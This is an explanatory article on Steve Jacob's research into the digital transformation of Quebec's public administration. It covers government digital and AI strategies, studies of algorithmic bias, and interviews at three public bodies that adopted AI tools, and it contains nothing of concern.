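# Steve Jacob's research on the digital transformation of Quebec's public administration

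## The research chair and the government plans it studies

Steve Jacob is a professor of political science at Université Laval in Quebec City. He studies how the government of Quebec moves its work and services onto digital technology, and how this affects public servants and the people they serve. He has also worked for years on policy evaluation and public ethics, and heads a laboratory on the performance and evaluation of public action. In 2025 the Canadian Association of Programs in Public Administration gave him its Kenneth Kernaghan prize for research excellence, in recognition of his whole career. Université Laval credited him at the time with 13 books and 67 peer-reviewed articles.

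Jacob holds the Chaire de recherche sur l'administration publique à l'ère numérique (research chair on public administration in the digital age), a professorship with its own research funding. The chair publishes many of its results in a numbered series of French-language reports, the Cahiers. The Treasury Board Secretariat (Secrétariat du Conseil du trésor), the department that serves the minister responsible for government administration, funds the chair. The Secretariat also wrote several of the plans whose effects Jacob's team studies.

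### Three terms and one permit

Politicians, consultants and academics use the vocabulary of digital transformation loosely. Jacob, Defacqz and Agossou (2022) distinguish three terms in *Promesses et défis de la transformation numérique du secteur public* ("Promises and challenges of the digital transformation of the public sector", the chair's Cahier no. 6).

Digitization (*numérisation*) means converting paper or other analogue information into digital form. For example, someone fills in a paper form and a clerk scans it. The same people then do the same checks in the same order as before.

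Digitalization (*digitalisation*) means using digital technology to work in new ways, with benefits beyond those of copying an existing process. The owner now applies online. Software checks that the form is complete, sends it to the inspector and the accounts office at once, and lets the owner see where the file stands.

Digital transformation (*transformation numérique*) is the broadest term and covers changes in an organisation's processes, culture and relations. Here the ministry asks why it needs the owner's address when another department already has it. It drops some steps, reassigns the clerks who used to key in forms, and writes to the owner before the permit expires.

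Jacob and colleagues warn that none of these definitions is widely accepted by practitioners or academics, and they advise anyone who uses the terms to define them. This advice is useful for reading government targets, because a ministry can remove all the paper from a process and report a success without having changed the process itself.

### How the chair came about

In May 2018 the Quebec government presented a strategy for a digital public administration, announced in the Gouvernement du Québec's *Dévoilement de la Stratégie pour une administration publique numérique* (2018). On 11 June it announced an agreement with Université Laval. According to the Gouvernement du Québec's *Création de l'Académie des transformations numériques* (2018) ("Creation of the academy of digital transformations"), it would invest 6 million Canadian dollars in an academy to train public servants and a research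 chair to analyse how digital change would affect public service jobs, so that the government could foresee which skills its staff would need. The government was then the largest employer in the province, with 61,422 people working in more than 400 specialties in the public service.

The chair opened more than two years later, on 18 November 2020, and by then its brief had grown. Université Laval said it would study the effects of digital transformation on public service employees, on the delivery of services, and on relations with the population. The team was to do field studies inside public organisations, follow research in Quebec and abroad, promote innovative practices and pass results on to practitioners. The Secretariat contributed 1 million dollars over five years, a period that ended in November 2025 if counted from the launch. The 6 million dollars of 2018 was for the academy and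 the chair together.

On the same day, the École nationale d'administration publique (ENAP), Quebec's school of public administration, launched a chair on the use of information resources, led by Daniel Caron. The Secretariat helps fund both chairs. Because the chairs also launched together and study related subjects, it is easy to credit one professor with the other's work.

### The government's plans since 2019

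In June 2019, the Secrétariat du Conseil du trésor published the plan that frames most of the chair's work, the *Stratégie de transformation numérique gouvernementale 2019-2023* ("Government digital transformation strategy"). Its stated vision was faster and more intuitive public services, and it set out six ambitions with ten numerical targets. The Secretariat took charge of the strategy and set up an internal centre of digital excellence, while every public body had to draw up its own transformation plan. The government had already set aside 955 million dollars in its ten-year infrastructure plan, and the Secretariat had a further provision of about 212 million for the strategy.

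| Ambition | Targets |
|---|---|
| Citizens at the centre of services, programmes and policies | Citizens help design 75% of new digital services; 75% of digital services evolve through citizens' continuous feedback; 75% of public consultations offer a digital way to take part |
| Citizens give their information only once | 50% of services do not ask again for information the administration already has |
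| Public bodies take the initiative in contacting citizens | Digital reminders go out for 60% of deadlines |
| Employees at the heart of the transformation | 100% of organisations put transformation measures in place; 60% of employees have a transformed workplace and new ways of working |
| Services digital from end to end | 75% of digital services have a usage rate above 75%; 75% of administrative processes run without paper |
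| Data put to use and returned to citizens | 60% of organisations release most of their data with high potential for reuse |

By the three definitions, some targets require more change than others. An office can meet the paper target almost entirely through digitization. The restaurant owner would notice the targets on asking for information only once and on sending reminders, because both require departments to change how they deal with the public. The target on employees comes closest to the chair's subject and is the hardest to measure, because someone has to decide when a way of working counts as transformed.

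The strategy came with a list of 16 actions, the Secrétariat du Conseil du trésor's *Mesures clés* (2019) ("Key measures"). The sixth was a strategy for artificial intelligence, which became the Secretariat's *Stratégie d'intégration de l'intelligence artificielle dans l'administration publique 2021-2026* (2021) ("Strategy for integrating artificial intelligence into public administration"), dated June 2021. It aimed to support public bodies in using AI while setting limits on that use, and to improve the quality, efficiency and fairness of services. Quebec's government had little experience with AI at the time. In 2020, when the pandemic drove up traffic on its main website, it set up a chatbot there, which it described as its first AI project in real service to citizens.

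The strategy has nine objectives under three headings: services, the readiness of the administration, and responsible practice. For the first two years, the Secrétariat du Conseil du trésor turned them into 18 actions in *Mesures clés 2021-2023* (2021). These included a first public consultation on AI in government, a laboratory for trying out AI systems, a governance framework and a public inventory of AI uses. None had a percentage target. The closest to a countable requirement was measure 2.4, which called on each public body to choose at least one process to automate and enter it in its transformation plan. Measure 4.3 named Jacob's chair as the body that would analyse how public service occupations will change.

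Responsibility then moved to the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique (the digital ministry), which is in charge of the 2019 strategy's successor, a cybersecurity and digital technology strategy dated July 2024 (Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique, 2024). In a memo to cabinet, *Stratégie gouvernementale de cybersécurité et du numérique 2024-2028*, the minister, Éric Caire (2024), presented it as a continuation of the earlier plan. The new strategy aims to strengthen cybersecurity, speed up digital transformation, and provide durable and secure infrastructure. It covers a little over 300 public bodies, including those in health and education. Caire told his colleagues that it would not generally require new spending by those bodies. The Gouvernement du Québec promised to publish results every year.

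This time the targets rise year by year. The share of online services for citizens that connect to the government's common login should rise from 8% in 2024–2025 to 100% in 2027–2028. The share of public bodies that have begun to map their data should rise from 15% to 100% over the same years. Quantifiable recurring benefits from technology projects should reach $100 million in the first year and $200 million in each of the last two. The ministry was also to count the AI initiatives under way in 2024–2025 and then increase that number by 10% a year.

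The AI target counts weak projects the same as good ones, and closing down a system that does not work moves the figure away from the target. The 2019 strategy had one target on employees' working conditions and another on services that respond to users' feedback, but none of the 11 indicators for 2024–2028 measures what happens to staff or whether users are satisfied. The current plan will therefore produce little evidence of its own on the first two of the chair's three objects of study.

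Caire also attached the 2021 AI strategy to the new plan. In 2025 the digital ministry, the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique, issued a second round of actions for the strategy, *Mesures clés 2024-2026*. It contains 13 measures, again without numerical targets. The ministry planned to make public bodies disclose when a service uses AI, to set rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound), and to propose a directive on automated decisions. It also reported that all the measures for 2021–2023 were complete or in progress, which is generous. It had put off the citizen consultation, the first measure on the 2021 list, because the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, a government-backed innovation council, was already leading a public reflection on AI. The new list also includes the 2021 governance framework as something still to adopt. The analyses of jobs continue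 too, though the ministry no longer says who will carry them out. The AI strategy ends in 2026, two years before the new plan does.

### Who examined the 2019 strategy

Jacob's chair does not appear to have published a direct evaluation of the 2019 strategy. The chair opened 17 months after the strategy came out, and its studies focus more on particular technologies, organisations and occupations than on the government's progress toward its targets. Jacob has also co-directed the public policy work at OBVIA, a Quebec-based observatory on the social effects of AI and digital technology. According to OBVIA's *Report on Public Policy Tools in Government AI Strategies Released*, he and Justin Lawarée analysed 28 AI strategies from Canada, the United States, France, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Their analysis examines how governments plan for AI and does not test whether Quebec met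 its targets.

The early research on measuring the strategy's progress came from ENAP. Caron (2020), in *Document d'appui à l'élaboration d'un baromètre* ("Supporting document for the design of a barometer"), reported on work dated October 2019 at Quebec's ministry of agriculture, fisheries and food. The ministry was one of two case studies. Caron's team interviewed 29 volunteers from every category of staff, for 30 to 60 minutes each, and coded the transcripts. The team wanted to work out a theory of change, an explicit chain of assumptions about what has to happen inside a ministry before it can reach the government's targets. Another organisation, CEFRIO, was to design the final indicators.

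Caron found the ministry too varied for a uniform transformation plan. It inspects food, supports farmers, issues permits and trains students, with nearly 70% of its roughly 1,500 employees in the regions. Outdated technology was the first obstacle, ahead of any rethinking of the work. The study is informative about obstacles, but it came four months after the strategy's launch, too early to judge results. Caron acknowledged that 29 interviews could not support conclusions about each branch of the ministry.

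The government put its own barometer online on 7 December 2020 and announced it in the Gouvernement du Québec's *Stratégie de transformation numérique gouvernementale 2019-2023* (2020). The barometer shows the public how much progress has been made towards the targets, but it is no substitute for an outside evaluation because the government is reporting on its own targets. Caron's chair also contributed to the next plan. Caire credited Caron and Nicolini (2022), in *La gouvernance informationnelle comme levier à la transformation vers le numérique* ("Information governance as a lever for the shift to digital"), with helping to identify the challenges that the 2024–2028 strategy should address.

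### The funder as an object of study

The Secretariat pays for Jacob's chair, appears as its partner in the Cahiers, and wrote both the 2019 strategy and the 2021 AI strategy. Measure 4.3 also assigned the chair a task, so Jacob's team both studies the government's AI policy and carries out a small part of it. At the launch in 2020, Caire, then the minister delegate for digital transformation, said the state could count on the two chairs as partners in achieving its vision.

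The arrangement has advantages. Outsiders rarely get to question public servants about systems that are still being built, and a partner at the centre of government can help researchers get this access for work such as the chair's 2022 study of AI in three public organisations. The arrangement also keeps the research close to practical problems. Jacob and colleagues chose the themes of Cahier no. 6 after discussions with public servants who had to carry out the transformation and wondered how they would manage it.

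The risk to independence lies mostly in the choice of questions, because a funder can influence what researchers study without changing their findings. Cahier no. 6 covers what digital transformation is, why a public organisation should undertake it and how. Those are sensible topics for a practical guide, but they don't address whether a particular project was worth its cost. Researchers who will need further access or a renewed grant also have a reason to word criticism gently, and employees may speak less freely when a central department pays for the interview. None of this is evidence that the Secretariat has altered a result.

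A notice in Cahier no. 6 states that the analyses are the responsibility of their authors alone and are not an official position. The authors can therefore disagree with the government, which can ignore their conclusions. The notice does not identify who proposed the topic or who saw the draft. The overlap has decreased since the digital ministry took over the plans, although the Secretariat still commented on parts of the 2024 strategy. For the work on the 2019 and 2021 plans, the source of the money gives no reason to doubt Jacob's team when it reports that a government project fell short, but any successes it reports are worth checking against figures from elsewhere.

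## What the literature reviews and document studies found

Some of Jacob's studies rely only on other researchers' articles, government strategies and published accounts of AI systems abroad. These studies give Quebec's public servants an overview of what governments promise and what has gone wrong elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about Quebec itself, because plans and foreign cases cannot show whether a Quebec ministry carried out a measure or whether it worked.

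### Pillars, levels and reasons in Cahier no. 6

Cahier no. 6, the guide that took its themes from discussions with public servants, is the broadest of these reviews. Jacob and colleagues drew on research from Quebec, the rest of Canada and other countries. They collected no new data and do not describe a systematic search of the literature, so the Cahier is better read as informed advice than as an assessment of the evidence for each claim.

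In their account, digital transformation has three pillars. Dematerialisation means getting rid of paper and other physical media. Automation hands simple, repetitive tasks to software, increasingly with the help of AI. Disintermediation removes the people or offices between the provider of a service and its user. The restaurant owner who needs a permit would deal directly with the office that issues it. Inside the ministry, employees can also approve a file without sending it through several levels of management. Disintermediation is probably the hardest of the three for a ministry to accept, since managers lose some control over files.

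The authors also describe five levels of digital government, which they took from work that Xavier and Choi published in 2021.

| Level | What the government does |
|---|---|
| 1. Online administration | Puts services online for convenience and savings, while data stay in separate units |
| 2. Open government | Releases data that outsiders can reuse, and promotes transparency and participation |
| 3. Data-centred government | Collects data strategically and looks for new ways to use them |
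| 4. Fully transformed government | Moves data regularly between units to improve services |
| 5. "Intelligent" government | Makes data-based innovation routine everywhere, even during a crisis |

Jacob and colleagues note that the first two levels often exist side by side, with different priorities, so the levels are not strictly sequential. They give no thresholds for moving from one level to the next and do not place Quebec on the scale. A ministry could be at several levels at once if, for example, it publishes open data but still asks citizens for an address that another department already holds.

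They give three reasons for a public organisation to transform itself. Efficiency at lower cost has the most figures to support it. When Revenu Québec, the provincial tax agency, moved individual tax returns from manual filing to an online service, the cost of a transaction fell by about 97%. A barcode system cut it by 66%. Visits to the province's tourism website rose by 11 million between 2000 and 2006, while the number of information clerks stayed the same. Both examples come from a 2009 article by Boudreau. They concern high-volume services that are relatively easy to put online, and the lower cost per tax return doesn't show how much the agency spent on building the system.

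The second reason is collaborative governance, in which citizens and other interested parties help design services. This should make services fit people's needs better and give government action more legitimacy. The third is public value, which includes faster and more transparent social services and the use of assistive technology in fields such as health and education. Jacob and colleagues provide much less measurement for these two reasons than for the first. They also point out that digital transformation has no political aim of its own, so a government can use it for different ends, which people can judge.

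### Advice on users, structures and data

Jacob and colleagues recommend that an organisation begin by measuring its digital maturity, then choose a first project that is feasible and acceptable to users and staff. They advise particular care with projects that could affect vulnerable people, such as social assistance recipients.

One of their best examples is Denmark's automation of business registration. Danish tax laws were too vague for software to put each new business in the right category, so the government had to rewrite the definitions first. Software now completes more than 98% of the registration tasks in seconds, without human intervention. An administration may therefore have to simplify its rules before it buys any technology.

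For users, the main danger is that a digital service adds to the work of dealing with the state. Jacob and colleagues use Herd and Moynihan's concept of administrative burden, which covers learning costs (finding out what a service is and whether one qualifies), compliance costs (gathering documents, paying fees or travelling) and psychological costs (the stress or loss of autonomy people may feel). A website can reduce compliance costs for a confident user but increase all three for someone without a good connection or a good command of French. Jacob and colleagues warn against explaining a service online and then sending people to an office or a telephone line to obtain it. As one response to unequal access, they cite France, which introduced vouchers worth 50 or 100 euros for 10 or 20 hours of digital training.

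On structures, they reproduce Clarke's 2020 comparison of two approaches. In the older one, a department plans a whole system in advance, buys it from one of a few large suppliers and keeps it for its own use. In the newer one, teams build in small steps around users' needs, do more of the work in-house and share the result across government. The newer approach also requires more tolerance of risk. This is in tension with the advice to take care with social assistance, where a failed early version could leave someone without money for rent.

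They advise public bodies to protect confidentiality and match their security standards to the sensitivity of their data. Large stores of data also make AI possible. Australia's tax office, for instance, analysed the returns of more than a million small and medium-sized businesses to work out typical financial ratios for each industry, and now alerts businesses whose figures suggest they have under-reported their income.

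Most of these foreign success stories, including the Danish and Australian ones, come from a single guide that McKinsey published in 2016. McKinsey is a consulting firm that advises governments on such projects, so the examples show what is possible but do not replace independent evaluations. Jacob and colleagues give less space to failures. In their conclusion, they mention the Canadian government's Phoenix pay system and the British health service's National Programme for IT as large projects that got out of control, but they do not analyse what went wrong, which would have taught managers about to start a large project a lot.

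### Summaries of other researchers' papers

The chair also publishes short French summaries of other researchers' work. Each gives the full reference, then the context, definitions, results, key messages for policy and practice, method and limits, and funding. *Les perspectives du gouvernement numérique comme domaine de recherche et de pratique* ("Prospects for digital government as a field of research and practice") summarizes a 2020 article by H. J. Scholl on the history and future of the field. Scholl reports that the number of peer-reviewed publications on digital government rose from 144 to 3,697 in the first decade of this century. He also finds that researchers have concentrated on good results and neglected projects that meet their goals but have undesirable effects. Cahier no. 6 has some of the same imbalance.

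The entry on method is probably the most useful part of the format, because a busy manager can see from it whether a finding comes from a survey, an experiment or, as with Scholl's article, a theoretical argument. But the entry on limits for that article says only that none were identified. Scholl probably listed none, and the chair adds no criticism of its own. The summary also uses *numérisation* to mean society's growing dependence on digital data and processes, which is much broader than the definition in Cahier no. 6.

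Another summary by the Chaire de recherche sur l'administration publique à l'ère numérique covers a paper that divides the risks of AI into design errors, malicious intentions and the absence of humans from the process. The paper also describes several countries' AI strategies, a subject Jacob has also researched.

### What governments put in their AI strategies

Jacob and Justin Lawarée published their content analysis of AI strategies in 2022, in a 41-page report, *Les mesures publiques dans les stratégies gouvernementales en matière d'intelligence artificielle* ("Public measures in government AI strategies"). In a content analysis, researchers break texts into units and sort them into categories. Jacob and Lawarée used public measures, the actions a government proposes to take, as their units. The 28 strategies contained nearly 500 measures, an average of about 18 each.

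OBVIA reports that the most common measures were those that build organisations' capabilities and those that use economic means to develop AI. It attributes the number of economic measures to the strategies' focus on industrial applications and to the demand for talent. Ethics appeared in some of the documents but not systematically. OBVIA's account of the results gives no percentages, does not set out the full coding scheme and does not name the least common kind of measure. It lists Canada among the governments covered but does not mention Quebec, so the province's AI strategy may not be among the documents studied.

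That strategy seems to differ from the general pattern, at least on paper, because responsible practice is one of its three headings. It covers AI inside the administration, so industrial subsidies are also less relevant to it. But counting measures gives a large research fund the same weight as a promise to hold a workshop.

Lawarée and Chanut (2025), in *L’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle dans les organisations publiques* ("The use of artificial intelligence in public organisations"), report that Quebec's public inventory contained 168 declared AI initiatives in 65 public bodies. They write that such figures show how far AI has spread but relatively little about its effects on organisations, their work or their accountability. They add that researchers still have few established frameworks for evaluating those effects once a system is in use.

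### The argument about algorithmic decisions

In Cahier no. 6, Jacob and colleagues wrote that digital processes can reduce errors and lower the risk of discrimination. Three years later, Jacob was much more concerned with how automated systems can cause both. In *Quand l'algorithme décide* ("When the algorithm decides"), Jacob and Brousseau (2025) accept that public bodies turn to AI hoping for faster, more efficient, more objective and better services, but argue that the algorithms that help officials decide have produced errors and fed discrimination in many countries. The two positions are compatible, because software that applies rules more consistently than a tired clerk can also apply a bad rule to everyone.

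Jacob and Sébastien Brousseau, a sociologist who works at OBVIA, discussed their book in *Qui prend la décision la plus équitable* ("Who makes the fairest decision"), a Université Laval article of 20 May 2025. Jacob said that AI creates an illusion of precision, infallibility and objectivity. Brousseau said that public bodies adopt AI to become more transparent and less biased, on the theory that decisions are more impartial when fewer people take part in them. He saw a paradox in this, because the systems are rather opaque and reproduce the biases of the society that supplies their data.

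The book catalogues more than 20 biases and shows at which stage of a project each one arises. For example, an agency may want software to find people who receive benefits they are not entitled to. If it defines the problem only as overpayment, the software will not identify people who receive too little. If inspectors used to check immigrants more often than other people, the agency's records will contain more cases of fraud by immigrants, and a system trained on those records will flag immigrants more often. Once the system is running, officials may stop questioning its scores. Cleaning the data corrects only some of these biases, so Jacob criticises organisations that remove bias at one stage and assume that the other stages need no attention.

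The main foreign case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax administration used an algorithm that assigned immigrants a higher risk of fraud, and the government resigned in 2021. Lawarée and Chanut, citing a parliamentary inquiry, report that nearly 20,000 parents' files were wrongly treated as fraudulent. They write that the system contributed to this result, so there may have been other causes, such as how officials used the scores.

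One chapter of the book matches solutions to particular problems. In the interview, Jacob stressed thinking carefully about the problem before building a system, checking at every stage, and continuing the work after launch. He considers ignorance of the technology the greatest risk, and said that every administration is exposed to scandal but can anticipate it. He was speaking about governments in general and did not accuse any Quebec body of using a biased system. He also said that some ombudsmen had told him they felt powerless when a citizen complained about a decision made by AI. Quebec's ombudsman, the Protecteur du citoyen, wrote the preface and found the book's analytical grid useful. That is a good sign that the grid meets a need, but only comparing projects that use it with projects that don't could show whether it prevents bias.

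### How far foreign cases apply to Quebec

*L'IA dans le secteur public* ("AI in the public sector"; Jacob and Brousseau, 2024), published a year before the same authors' book about errors, describes 11 AI systems in countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. It deliberately leaves out cases that had provoked public controversy, including the Dutch one. Jacob and Brousseau used only public documents, some of them from companies that sell AI, and tried to separate facts from promotion. They sorted the systems by who benefits directly (users, employees or the organisation) and by four degrees of autonomy. In the summer of 2023, they held three workshops to discuss the ethical questions, each with five to seven participants from OBVIA's research network.

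The 2024 study, which the digital ministry helped fund, openly and deliberately excludes notorious failures, while the 2025 book looks for errors. A Quebec minister therefore cannot learn from either work how often such systems fail. Jacob and Brousseau also wrote in 2024 that applying their ethical findings to Quebec's political and administrative conditions would require further analysis.

There are still good reasons to take the foreign failures seriously. Nantel, Poisson and colleagues (2026) count 258 algorithms in Quebec's inventory in *Encadrer l'usage de l'IA dans les services publics* ("Regulating the use of AI in public services"), a brief that OBVIA sent to the Protecteur du citoyen in July 2026. Jacob and Brousseau did not write the brief, but it cites their book. Revenu Québec has a tool that detects and ranks files at risk of tax non-compliance. Like the Dutch system, it directs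 officials' attention to people who may have broken the rules. Other systems help prevent students from dropping out of school, or help select files for examination at the Curateur public, which protects people who are unable to look after their own affairs.

That resemblance justifies an inspection but does not show that Quebec's tools discriminate. To determine whether they do, one would have to know which personal characteristics each tool uses, whether it wrongly flags some groups more often than others, what an official does with a flagged file, and how a person can contest the result. The type of system also matters. Nantel and colleagues distinguish AI from other algorithms and from simple automation because the risks differ. Alpha, one of the organisations in the chair's 2022 interview study, automates some decisions, which raises different questions from a score that an official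 can ignore.

Some of Quebec's safeguards were also still at the planning stage. Besides the disclosure rule, the Gouvernement du Québec's *Synthèse des mesures clés 2024-2026* ("Summary of key measures") lists work to determine a suitable legal framework for AI.

A study that relies only on plans or announcements can miss what later happens to the projects. On 29 February 2024 the minister for digital affairs presented a chatbot for the government's open data website and the automation of two office processes, checking suppliers' invoices and enrolling public servants in group insurance. The ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique later decided not to put the chatbot into service, after trouble with slow responses, errors and complex questions, according to an internal note from November 2024 included in *Demande d'accès aux documents* (2026), the ministry's reply to an access-to-information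 request. According to the same note, the ministry had tried out prototypes of the two automated processes in its offices but concluded that it was not mature enough to deploy them. Data were hard to obtain, in-house expertise was too low, and at least one of the processes needed improvement before it could be automated.

Denmark ran into that last obstacle with its tax laws, so in this case a foreign example from Cahier no. 6 applied to Quebec rather well. The note still describes the prototypes as promising, and the ministry counted 37 other chatbot or virtual assistant projects in development across the public service. The ministry released the note only in July 2026. The following month, Université Laval (2026) announced a partnership with the ministry to create a secure test bed for AI in public services, with 2.1 million dollars over two years.

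## Interviews in three public organisations that adopted AI

Jacob and Souissi (2022) interviewed people in three public organisations, which they call Alpha, Beta and Delta, to find out what happens when public servants start to work with an AI system. They report the interviews in *L'intelligence artificielle dans l'administration publique au Québec* ("Artificial intelligence in Quebec's public administration", the chair's Cahier no. 5).

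OBVIA helped the researchers choose cases that differed in sector, technology and progress. Between 26 January and 20 April 2021, the researchers held 20 interviews of about an hour each, eight at Alpha and six at each of the other two organisations. They spoke to managers, computer specialists and other employees whose work the tools affected, and read internal documents where they could get them. They looked at each organisation separately, then pooled the transcripts for a thematic analysis, grouping what people said into themes that emerged from the interviews. This method is good for learning how a project unfolded and what people thought of it, but it cannot show how common those experiences are.

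| | Alpha | Beta | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Decides simple requests without a public servant | Writes up call-centre agents' spoken summaries of calls | Answers citizens' questions on a web portal |
| Origin | Too many requests for too few staff | An innovation unit offered it to the call centre | A wish to make information easier to find |
| Stage in early 2021 | In use for about ten years | Pilot had just ended | Developed but not yet deployed |

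The interviews took place before ChatGPT came out, so the study is now mostly a history of early adoption. OBVIA and Quebec's public research funds paid for the study. OBVIA was also advising Delta on rules for the ethical use of data, and an organisation that seeks such advice is probably more careful than most.

### How Alpha automated its decisions

Before automation, Alpha received about a million requests a year, some with a legal deadline of 24 hours. Employees were retiring, and budget limits made it hard to replace them. Outside consultants suggested that software could make the whole decision on the simplest requests. In 2008 Alpha began working with a specialist in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, and the tool went into service in the early 2010s.

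Every request goes through the tool, which picks out the types it can handle and accepts those that meet the rules. Employees deal with the rest, including any that the tool would refuse. The automation rate, the share of requests that the tool decides without a public servant, was 4% at first. It rose to 33% after technicians improved the tool's rules for extracting information, and by 2021 it was about 55% of eligible requests, or 35% of all requests. Those last two figures imply that about 64% of Alpha's requests were of a type the tool could handle. Jacob and Souissi specify which requests the rate covers only for 2021, but the earlier rates presumably also refer to eligible requests and so are comparable with the 55%.

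Alpha compared error rates by counting how often it had to correct a decision. The rate was 0.4% for the tool and 1% for employees, but the tool handled only simple cases, which Jacob and Souissi acknowledge could explain the difference. For example, if employees made errors in 0.2% of simple files and 1.2% of complex ones, and a fifth of their files were simple, their overall error rate would be 1%, but their rate on simple files would be half the tool's. These numbers are invented, but the published results don't rule them out.

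The tool's refusals also went to employees, so a wrong refusal by the tool was not final. Employees' wrong acceptances and wrong refusals could both be final. Applicants are also less likely to complain about a wrong acceptance than about a wrong refusal, so a count of corrections may miss more of the tool's errors than of the employees'. It would be fairer to compare them on the same sample of simple files, using employees who had not seen the tool's answers.

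In the first months, employees checked one automated decision in ten. Alpha later reduced this to one in 60. If Alpha still received a million requests a year, the tool would decide about 350,000 of them and get about 1,400 wrong. Checking one in 60 would cover about 5,800 decisions and find about 23 of those errors. That is enough to notice a general drop in quality, but Alpha would learn of most individual errors only if applicants reported them. It had set up a call centre to take such complaints.

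A committee of four also monitors the tool: Alpha's director, a representative of the business side and two employees from the service concerned. Every week, they review its operating data and look for the reason if the automation rate has fallen. They also make sure the software is updated when the law changes. This is probably the practice most worth copying, because people who know the files still supervise the tool years after its launch.

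Alpha did not cut jobs, and it needed more staff than before because requests were increasing. Employees named the tool Bill, and one said she would curl up in her office and cry if Alpha took it away. Another respondent said the work had become more tiring in one respect, because an occasional easy file used to be a pleasant break.

### Beta's pilot and the monitoring of calls

When citizens call Beta with a request, an agent has to write a summary for the department that will deal with it. With the new tool, the agent says certain trigger words and restates the request aloud, and the software writes it down. The caller can correct any misunderstanding on the spot. The call centre's managers preferred this tool to a robot that would answer citizens by itself, which they feared would dehumanise the service.

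The pilot started badly. The first version had bugs and made calls longer, and the agents had to test it on real calls. Nobody had explained clearly enough that the pilot was meant to adapt an unfinished tool. The agents also worried that colleagues in other departments, who did not know about the test, would blame them for badly written requests. All of them wanted to leave the pilot at some point, and one did within days.

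One agent who stayed said they had hated the robot and for up to two months had wanted to stop, but would not want to lose it now. In the meantime, the developer had worked with this agent almost every day and added functions on request. Managers had also relaxed the targets for the number and length of calls and set aside time for testing. This is good evidence that patient support can overcome a poor start, but only two agents were testing the tool after the withdrawal, and an entire call centre would not get so much attention.

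During the pilot, Beta added functions that changed how managers supervise agents. Supervisors used to listen to five or six calls per agent each month. The software now analyses every call and reports, for instance, whether agents give their names, whether they are in a good mood and which types of request they find difficult. Jacob and Souissi expect supervisors to spend less time checking and more time coaching.

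Participants said that agents did not see this as increased surveillance, at least for now. Managers reported that agents had never followed the call procedure so closely. They credited the tool, whose trigger words prompt agents to restate the request. But people also tend to follow rules more closely when they know someone is checking. Jacob and Souissi leave surveillance to future research and do not describe any limits on how managers may use the data. A union would want to know whether a low score could affect someone's job. One manager worried that agents who rely on the tool might no longer be able to manage without it during a breakdown.

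### Contracts, data and the loss of experts

Buying AI was slow in all kinds of projects because a public tender can take months. Several participants wanted contracts better suited to AI. Jacob and Souissi point out that Quebec's rules already allow a competitive dialogue, in which a public body discusses possible solutions with suppliers before they make their final offers. Five years later, in *Inventaire des questions juridiques liées à l’intelligence artificielle dans les marchés publics* ("Inventory of legal questions about AI in public procurement"), Larouche and Lunardi (2026) described these questions as complex and still poorly documented, particularly in Quebec and Canada. Their list includes dependence on suppliers and the maintenance of systems after purchase.

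The location of data also influenced technical choices. Beta's policy required technology based in Canada, but at the time the AI services it wanted to build into its applications ran only in American data centres. It therefore added AI to its call centre, which already recorded calls with citizens' consent, and the recordings stayed where they had always been stored. Delta chose open-source software so that it could keep citizens' data on its own servers.

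The loss of experts was probably the most serious problem. Delta's data scientist, who had led the project, left before the assistant went into use. At Alpha, most interviewees said the tool had stagnated, and some considered it obsolete. Only one person on the team still understood how it worked, so Alpha had little capacity to repair a tool it relied on for a third of its decisions.

Jacob and Souissi conclude that the key to success is to put the organisation's needs before the technology. As one participant put it, nobody needs a Ferrari to drive from Montreal to Quebec City when a Toyota Corolla will do. The advice is sensible, but these cases do not prove it. Only Alpha began with a specific operational problem, yet Jacob and Souissi also report good results from Beta's pilot.

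### Four recommendations on managing change

Based on the interviews, Jacob and Souissi recommend that organisations begin managing change early, communicate openly and reassuringly, involve employees and future users in development, and support staff when the tool arrives. Delta, for example, put people from human resources and communications on the project team and held monthly meetings about progress and mistakes. Some managers advised introducing a tool to one group of employees at a time, starting with those most comfortable with technology, so that a technical failure would not affect the whole service.

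The evidence for the advice is uneven. Most of the study's evidence on support during deployment comes from Beta, since Delta had not deployed its tool and Alpha's employees barely had to change their routines. The study also has no comparison group of projects that ignored the advice.

The study also found that staff accept a tool faster when it is more autonomous, because it disturbs their habits less. Alpha and Beta fit this pattern, although Alpha's employees were describing ten years of use and Beta's only a few months. But more autonomous tools pose a greater risk to the public, since an agent can correct a bad transcription, whereas Alpha's tool makes the decision itself. How easily staff accept a system is therefore a poor guide to how much checking it needs.

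### What Alpha told its users and its staff

At first, Alpha did not tell applicants that it had automated some decisions. It assumed that they might take offence if a machine made a mistake, and few people knew much about AI at the time. Employees even told applicants that staff always checked requests. Some applicants worked out that decisions were automated when answers came back very quickly. By 2021 Alpha had stopped hiding the automation, but employees who took complaints still avoided blaming the machine for errors, to protect the reputations of both the machine and Alpha. Some employees were uncomfortable with this and thought Alpha should admit the errors.

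The law has since changed. Boudreau (2025) explains in *Le déploiement des systèmes d’intelligence artificielle en administration publique* ("The deployment of AI systems in public administration") that a public body must inform people when it makes a decision about them based exclusively on automated processing of their personal information. If they ask, it must also tell them what personal information it used and the reasons for the decision. These requirements are in section 65.2 of Quebec's law on access to documents and the protection of personal information, and have applied since 22 September 2023.

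If Alpha's tool uses personal information, Alpha would now have to disclose the automation to people whose requests the tool accepts. It would not have to tell those whose requests the tool first rejected, because an employee makes the final decision in those cases, so they might never learn that the tool was involved. The employee's review protects them only if the employee really examines the file. Beta's and Delta's tools do not make decisions, so the duty does not cover them, but the broader disclosure rule that the digital ministry has planned might.

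Alpha also gave its own employees less information. At first, when the tool did not accept a request, employees received the file with detailed system messages. They found the messages confusing and tried to work out why this had happened, and managers noticed that this lowered employees' trust in the tool's results. Managers then replaced the messages with a generic one, and employees now treat such files as if the tool had never processed them. Yet Jacob and Souissi also report that employees trust a tool more when they understand it better.

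The two findings can be partly reconciled, because knowing in general what a tool can and cannot do is different from having to decipher a technical message in every file. Employees who see only the generic message don't know the tool's reasons, so they are also less likely to copy its mistakes, an advantage that Jacob and Souissi do not discuss. But they lose information that could help them notice when the tool keeps rejecting valid requests for the same reason. A short explanation in plain language, shown after the employee has decided, could provide that information without making the employee more likely to copy a mistake.

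### Later evidence from Quebec

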